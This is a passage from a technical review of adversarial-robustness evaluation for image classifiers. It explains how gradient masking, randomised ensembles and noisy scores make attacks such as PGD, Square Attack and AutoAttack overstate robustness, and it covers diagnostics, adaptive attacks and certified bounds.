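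Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on a defended ImageNet vision transformer. Averaging repeated answers succeeded 24.04% of the time, and switching directions succeeded 30.12% of the time. Square Attack succeeded 97.90% of the time on the undefended model, and the adversarial examples it found there would work just as well on the defended one.

### What randomness does to the search

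A random search also goes wrong if the same image can get different scores. Suppose a defence picks one of three models at random to answer each query. For a picture of a cat, the models' margins are 1, 2 and 3. One square would lower them to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, while another would raise them to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

If the model with the lowest margin scored the current image, the best margin so far is 1. The helpful square gives a lower margin only if the same model also scores the new image, so the attack rejects that square two times in three. If the model with the highest margin scored the current image, the best margin so far is 3. The harmful square then gives a lower margin whenever either of the other two models scores the new image, so the attack accepts it two times in three.

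The errors do not cancel out over a run. Square Attack stores the lowest score so far, so after a lucky draw, later images are less likely to beat it. In the example, the search ends up mainly targeting the model with the lowest margin. Even if it fools that model, the other two may still classify the image as a cat, and the defence would then be correct two times in three.

If the attack scored each image 20 times and compared the averages, it would judge a change of 0.5 correctly more often, about 97% of the time in this example. But with 5,000 forward passes, it could then try only 250 squares.

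Random Logit Scaling, a defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, makes a model's scores noisy without changing its predictions. It multiplies all the logits by one random factor between 0.5 and 10, chosen anew for each query. Suppose an image has a true margin of 2 and the factor is 0.5, so its displayed margin is 1. An image closer to being misclassified, with a true margin of 1.5, will show a smaller margin only if its factor is below 0.67, which happens less than 2% of the time. On the CIFAR-10 model that Javeri and colleagues tested, this defence lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 47.31%.

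Dashtbani and colleagues note that scaling does not stop attacks that use only labels. An attacker may also be able to undo the scaling, because a ratio of logit differences, such as the DLR loss, stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same number. Apart from rounding, this noise would not affect an attack that compared such ratios.

Ordinary noise has a similar effect. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 levels to each input raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1.6% to 46.4%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 100% to 97.4%. Input noise, unlike a change to the scores alone, can change the model's answers, so some adversarial examples that fool the undefended model may not fool the noisy one.

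### A front end that blocks gradient attacks

Boytsov and colleagues combined this kind of randomness with masked gradients. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and placed DnCNN, a small convolutional network originally designed to remove noise from images, in front of it. A skip connection carries the original image past DnCNN's layers, so the layers only need to supply a correction.

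They then trained only the front end, using adversarial examples made with PGD. They used an extremely small learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and trained for at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens. The front end stayed close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the combined model kept the original classifier's accuracy.

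This design has no obvious obstacle to gradients, since every step is differentiable and developers commonly use skip connections to help gradients pass through a network. Yet on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 91% accuracy on unaltered images, PGD with 50 steps and five starts lowered accuracy only to 88%, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks, APGD and FAB, lowered it to 75%.

Almost all of that robustness was false. Boytsov and colleagues reran PGD using only the classifier's gradient, a form of BPDA that ignores the front end on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. Square Attack, which uses no information about the front end, reduced it to 1%.

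The cause of the masking is still unclear. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during PGD on a larger network and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01, and the proportion was similar for a model without the front end. The front end did make extreme values more common, but saturation and vanishing gradients do not seem to explain the result.

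### Choosing among three models at random

So far this is a success for the black-box check. The outcome changed when Boytsov and colleagues built three such models and picked one at random for each prediction or gradient computation. These are their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18:

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
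| One model with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD and the random choice defeats Square Attack, but the front end has no effect on Square Attack and the random choice has almost none on PGD. Together they defeat both attacks, although the bypass shows that hardly any images are safe. Accuracy was still 70% after running APGD with averaged gradients and then Square Attack.

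PGD did well against the plain ensemble even without averaging. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to the three models' shared architecture, which let PGD find changes that fooled all of them. On ImageNet, plain ensembles did no better against Square Attack than single models, perhaps because their members were too similar for the random choice to matter.

The largest overestimates came from classifiers that had already had some adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at three budgets, added front ends, and tested everything at 8/255. For comparison they used a transfer attack, which ran APGD on the classifier alone and then showed the resulting images to the full model:

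| Training budget | Model | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack too | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | Random choice of three | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | Single | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4/255 | Random choice of three | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Single | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255 | Random choice of three | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

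At a training budget of 2/255, the ensemble's measured robust accuracy of 90.8% would have put it more than 15 points above the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, but its true robust accuracy was probably no more than about 18%. The attack-by-attack figures don't reveal the overstatement either, because Square Attack lowered the result by only 1.6 points, much as it might on a sound model.

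The single model's results are easier to interpret. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by 51 points after the gradient attacks had barely lowered it, which is a clear sign of masking. The final figure of 41.0% still overstated the model's robustness by at least 25.8 points. Square Attack had brought comparable models with no adversarial training to about 1%. Some adversarial training probably makes each square less effective, so 5,000 queries are no longer enough.

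### How much this says about AutoAttack

Boytsov and colleagues obtained the 90.8% by adding Square Attack to AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which omits it. No released version of AutoAttack includes this combination, and it was a more demanding test than the official version, which would have left 92.4%.

The ensemble also could not have entered RobustBench, which does not accept randomised models. That rule doesn't protect researchers who run AutoAttack on their own models. Boytsov and colleagues say that they had done this themselves without realising that the attack could fail. When the standard version detects random outputs, it prints a warning that recommends the version without Square Attack, but they call this warning "easy-to-miss". A developer can also make a model random by accident by leaving it in training mode, which keeps dropout active and so switches off random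 parts of the network.

The samples were small, with 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain the main result, because the 99% confidence intervals, 90.8 ± 2.5% and 18.2 ± 3.6%, are far apart. Differences of a few points between other models are less certain.

Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack when the underlying gradients were useful. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a vision transformer, with adversarial training but no front ends. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with 64–67% accuracy. AutoAttack left them with 29%, 42% and 47%, depending on the training budget, slightly below the 30%, 47% and 52% that PGD left their individual members on average.

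The single model with 41.0% is therefore the strongest evidence against AutoAttack's standard version. It is deterministic, so the ban on randomised models would not exclude it, and all four standard attacks ran on it as intended.

### Other recent overestimates

*Auto-ART*, which reviews recent work on robustness testing and describes its own framework, lists further cases from 2025, including one on diffusion-based purification. In this defence, a generative model adds noise to an image and cleans it up before it reaches the classifier. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and tested too few random outcomes. With both problems fixed, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned images. Square Attack would be a poor safeguard here because the scores it compares also vary with the random cleaning.

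In another case, the training method TRADES produced masked gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term, although nothing in the method is meant to interfere with gradients. *Auto-ART* also reports that an attack designed for imbalanced gradients, the problem Ma and colleagues described, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This count does not show how large the overestimates were, but it does mean they were not limited to randomised models or altered scores.

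## Stronger checks: warning signs, adaptive attacks and certified bounds

An attack that fails because of masking often produces results that would make no sense on a robust model. Athalye and colleagues list five such results as warning signs, though they note that the list may not cover every case of masking. An evaluator can check for all five using standard attacks and random sampling.

### Five warning signs

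If FGSM, which takes a single step, fools a model more often than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a low local maximum of the loss that FGSM's larger step skipped. The comparison doesn't help when both attacks fail for the same reason, as on the saturated ballot classifiers, where neither attack would have had a gradient to follow.

A black-box attack that lowers accuracy more than PGD also suggests masking, but a weak one can miss it, as happened with Kim and Wang's model. A small advantage over PGD can also be a false alarm. Gomes tested a network adversarially trained at 16/255 and measured 38.0% accuracy under PGD, 36.0% under the black-box attack SPSA and 33.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD's estimate was not far off. The difference between SPSA and PGD was only four images in a sample of about 200.

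An attacker with no limit on the change can turn every image into the same grey square, so an attack that still fails on many images is not working properly. A budget of half the colour range is enough, because every colour value can then reach the middle. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the grey square the same label can have a true robust accuracy of at most 10% at that budget. A defence based on error-correcting codes had a published accuracy of nearly 40% there, which Tramèr and colleagues call a "tell-tale sign" of masking. They reduced its accuracy to 5% at a budget of just 0.031. But a masked model can still pass this test if PGD finds errors far from the original image and misses the nearby ones.

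Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Finding an adversarial example this way is strong evidence that PGD failed, but it is rare even on fragile models. Suppose that all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image affect the margin equally, and that moving them all by one level in the right direction causes an error. A working gradient attack then needs only an eighth of the usual eight-level budget. Random changes of +8 or −8 mostly cancel out, so each random point has about a two-in-a-trillion chance of causing an error. With 100,000 points, the chance of finding even one error is about two in ten million.

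Finally, a much larger perturbation budget should make an attack much more successful. Gomes ran PGD at 8/255 and 16/255 on eleven published defences. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points on nine of them, but by only 3.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation and 6 on feature scattering. PGD also overstated the robustness of these two defences the most. An evaluator who checked only whether success increased at all would have missed both.

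The table compares these two with the model by Carmon and colleagues and with an otherwise ordinary network whose training capped the gradients used to update its weights ("gradient clipping"). It gives accuracy under each attack:

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 66.5% | 59.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
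| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the network with gradient clipping by 11.5 points, even though the network passes every test in the table. PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM or SPSA does, a larger budget lowers it further, and an unlimited budget brings it to zero. Gomes still identified the network as masked from an additional sign, a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. But an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 had an even larger gap, with 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The gap shows that a single-step attack is unreliable, which need not be a problem for someone using PGD.

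### AutoAttack's flag for unreliable results

AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. According to *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the leaderboard's maintainers then run further attacks and invite others to do so. The paper's example is the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network, on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered the measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

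The flag was useful here because Square Attack worked well enough to reveal the problem. Square Attack barely lowered accuracy on some of the randomised ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built, so it would have given little warning there.

RobustBench deals with some other problems by excluding classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, whose outputs are random, or that run an optimisation loop before making a prediction. Croce and colleagues say they would relax these rules if a reliable standard test for such models became available.

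### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the search for warning signs into six automatic tests. Each test looks for a particular fault and comes with a suggested remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
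| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but ended on an image that the model gets right | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
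| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 2.00 to 0.50 in 90 steps and to 0.47 by step 100. The last ten steps contributed 0.03 of the total improvement of 1.53, or about 2%, so the evaluator should run the attack for longer.

Silent success comes from a bug in the attack code rather than from the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Like gradient masking, this bug can make a model seem more robust than it is.

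Before starting the full attack, the evaluator checks a small sample for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either fault would waste the computation. The other tests run after the attack because they need its results.

A masked model can avoid triggering any of the six indicators. In the earlier example of a level surface with a cliff, the gradient is exactly zero on the level part, which triggers the indicator for unavailable gradients. If that part sloped very slightly away from the cliff, the gradient would be available and stable, and PGD would soon settle at the wrong end of the permitted range. Without that limit, PGD might continue in the same direction until it found a distant error. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still exist even when no indicator is triggered. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs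 but can't show that a program has none.

### Measuring the gradients

The network with gradient clipping passed the behavioural tests but scored very low on Gomes's two preferred measures, with 0.12 for FGSM–PGD similarity and 0.06 for the steadiness of PGD's direction. FGSM–PGD similarity was between 0.65 and 0.77 for the nine published defences without obvious masking, but only 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for feature scattering.

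The undefended ResNet-18 scored even lower on both measures, at 0.06 and 0.04, although PGD fooled it on every image. A low score means that the gradient changes direction a lot, but an attack may still succeed.

Another measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), tests whether PGD has finished climbing. It uses the gradient at PGD's final image xₖ to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget:

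FOSC = max over permitted x′ of ⟨x′ − xₖ, ∇L(xₖ)⟩ = ε · ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x, ∇L(xₖ)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose an image has only two colour values, the budget is 8 levels, and the final slopes are +0.02 and −0.01 per level. If PGD has raised the first value by 8 and lowered the second by 8, no permitted move would raise the loss further according to these slopes, so the FOSC is zero. If PGD has raised both by 8, lowering the second by 16, to the other end of its allowed range, would raise the loss by about 0.16, which is the FOSC.

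On a rugged surface, the slopes keep changing direction, so PGD often ends with many values in the wrong place and a high FOSC. The measure is much less useful on a saturated model, because if the gradient is zero, the FOSC is zero too, as it is when PGD has reached the best corner of the permitted region.

### Masked gradients in TRADES

Researchers often use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, as a baseline for new defences. It minimises

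cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over permitted x′ of KL(f(x), f(x′))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's class probabilities differ between the original image and the altered one. The weight β sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, noticed that the penalty resembles logit pairing and checked whether it could mask gradients in the same way.

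They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Two runs that differed only in their random seed produced very different models:

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

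A developer who used PGD to compare the two models would have picked the unstable one, which was only about half as robust according to AutoAttack. Square Attack was by far the strongest single attack on it, so large gains from Square Attack also occur outside MNIST models and k-WTA networks.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128, seven of ten with batches of 256 and none of ten with batches of 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented instability even with the smallest batches. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable in every CIFAR-100 setting they tried, while with β = 6 at most one in ten was. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it appeared in one of six runs with β = 1 and in none with a higher β. These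 counts could be too low, since the criterion misses any masked model that Square Attack fails to expose.

In one unstable run, the FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 of 200, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The model's accuracy on adversarial training images also briefly exceeded its accuracy on the unaltered ones, so the training attack was making the images easier to classify. Some runs later recovered without intervention, apparently after an unusually large weight update.

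Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever the FOSC passes a threshold, which causes a large update. With the seeds that had produced unstable models, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, even though the models had improved.

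### Problems with newer diagnostics

*Auto-ART* checks for masking before its main attacks. Its measure is also called FOSC, but it is a different quantity, the average length of the gradient, with a warning above 0.1. By Gomes's figures, Adversarial Interpolation and feature scattering both average about 0.02 and would pass, while an undefended WideResNet that PGD always fools averages 0.21 and would trigger the warning.

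The measurements are also hard to compare. *Auto-ART* gives 0.14 for a model listed on RobustBench as Wong2020Fast and flags it, while Gomes measured 0.011 for a model with the same label and did not consider it masked. *Auto-ART* reports that its check detected 92% of 12 known cases, but it chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same cases.

Another approach is to record everything that happens during a PGD run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) did this for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2. Under attack at a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24% respectively, yet their losses rose in much the same way during PGD, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that such loss paths don't measure robustness.

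The comparison supports this less than it appears to, because Durgule recorded the paths at a budget of 0.1. The two networks were about equally robust at that budget, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are expected. The gradient directions were not similar, although the abstract describes them that way. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2.

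The apparently more robust network thus had less consistent gradients, which would count as a sign of masking under Gomes's measures. Either such measures can wrongly flag robust models, or PGD overstated this network's robustness. Durgule ran only PGD attacks, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one. The designers had already tested nearly all of these defences with attacks they called adaptive, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

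For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code and listed reasons why the original evaluation might have failed. They then designed a loss that gradient descent could optimise, ran the attack, and used the results to revise it. They preferred simple attacks because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails.

One of the defences, The Odds are Odd, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the logits change. The logits of ordinary adversarial examples often change too much or too little. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an unaltered image from another class and searched for a permitted change to the image under attack that would give it the same logits. Noise then changed its logits much as it would a normal image's. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17% at a budget of 8/255, and adding EOT reduced it to 0%.

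Another defence combined several random networks, four loss terms for each class and a test that rejected inputs with unusual class scores. Its designers had attacked all these parts at once and failed even with large changes to the images. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms much affected the class scores. They attacked that term alone, matched the class scores of normal images to pass the test, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

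AutoAttack is poorly suited to testing such defences because it searches only for inputs that the model misclassifies, without also trying to evade a detector. Even a perfect search fails if it optimises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many of the original evaluations had used losses without this property.

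None of the attacks needed new technical tools. The designers of all but one defence agreed that the attack on it worked, and the remaining designers did not reply.

### Smoothing a rugged surface

Some adaptive techniques work on a whole family of defences. For rugged surfaces, Eustratiadis and colleagues replace the loss at a point with its average over nearby points:

L̃(x) = E[ L(x + η) ], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

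The attacker estimates the gradient of L̃ by averaging the ordinary gradients at 16 random nearby points, then takes a normal PGD step.

The rippled surface described earlier shows why the spread of the points matters. Its trend is 0.05 per level, and ripples one level long add slopes of up to 0.31 in either direction. Averaging over Gaussian noise shrinks those extra slopes by a factor of exp(−2π²σ²), with σ in levels. If σ is 0.1, they still reach 0.26 and can outweigh the trend. If σ is 0.5, they shrink to about 0.002 and the averaged gradient always has the right sign. At that spread, an estimate from only 16 points still has the wrong sign about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for a single gradient. But if the points are too far apart, the estimate no longer describes the surface near the image.

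The method helped against defences with and without randomness. These are results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps:

| Defence | Random? | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | Yes | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | No | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | No | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing also strengthened ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, but the k-WTA network's accuracy under attack fell only from 70.2% to 64.5%. Without smoothing, ZOO did worse than PGD on every defence tested, so comparing the two would have given false reassurance.

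Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of k-WTA networks to almost zero by using 20,000 nearby points per step instead of 16, so the 30.7% here is probably still far too high. The same method can therefore greatly overestimate robustness or break the defence almost completely, depending on how thoroughly the attacker applies it.

### The cost of expert attacks

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This makes them hard to use on a leaderboard with more than a hundred entries. Researchers have since automated part of the work with programs that search combinations of attacks, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that blocks gradients, but these programs can only combine techniques that people have put into them.

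Language-model agents could do more of this work. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which agents tried to break defences. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified tasks, which resembled security exercises, but on only 13% of tasks with real code. A stronger model succeeded on 54% and 21%, respectively. Real research code is harder to work with because it depends on particular library versions and has many interacting parts. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

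Even if attacks took less compute, evaluators would still have to decide when to stop testing. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and no number of failed attacks can show that.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no permitted change to a particular image causes an error. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For the MNIST model with a proven bound of 93.32%, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images have neither a proof nor a successful attack.

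A simple way to get a proof is to track the possible range of every value the network computes. The permitted changes give a range for each colour value in the image. The verifier uses these to compute a range for each output of the first layer, then continues layer by layer up to the logits. If the lowest possible margin is positive, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

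These ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose the cat logit is 3 + x and the dog logit is 1 + x, with x between −2 and 2. The margin is always 2. But a verifier that tracks each logit separately gets a range of 1 to 5 for cat and −1 to 3 for dog, so its lower bound for the margin is 1 − 3 = −2, and the proof fails. Better verifiers account for shared terms like x, but they still have to approximate, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

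An exact method avoids this by considering each case separately. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear once the verifier fixes all the states. If the permitted changes could switch 50 units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Good methods rule out many of them at once, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that exact methods don't scale to large enough models.

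They also note that certified bounds often significantly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained for certification. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak proof method, just as a high accuracy under PGD may reflect a weak attack. *Auto-ART* supports a leading bound-based verifier only for networks with fewer than a million parameters, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. *Auto-ART* also cites a test suite that found bugs in three established verifiers, so a certified result can be wrong because of a software error.

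Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size, because it needs only their answers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that wins most often. If that class wins with probability p, which must be above one half, no change with an l-2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers the majority vote and not the original network, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty, since p is an estimate.

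*Auto-ART* allows up to 1,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the highest lower bound on p at that level is 0.993. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.62, which covers the usual CIFAR-10 l-2 budget of 0.5.

The usual l-infinity budget is much harder to cover. Its largest permitted changes have an l-2 length of 1.74, so certifying a radius that includes them requires σ to be at least 0.71, or 71% of the full colour range. Even with a million copies, σ would have to be at least 0.40. Noise that strong hides much of the image, and a classifier can be certified only on images it still recognises.
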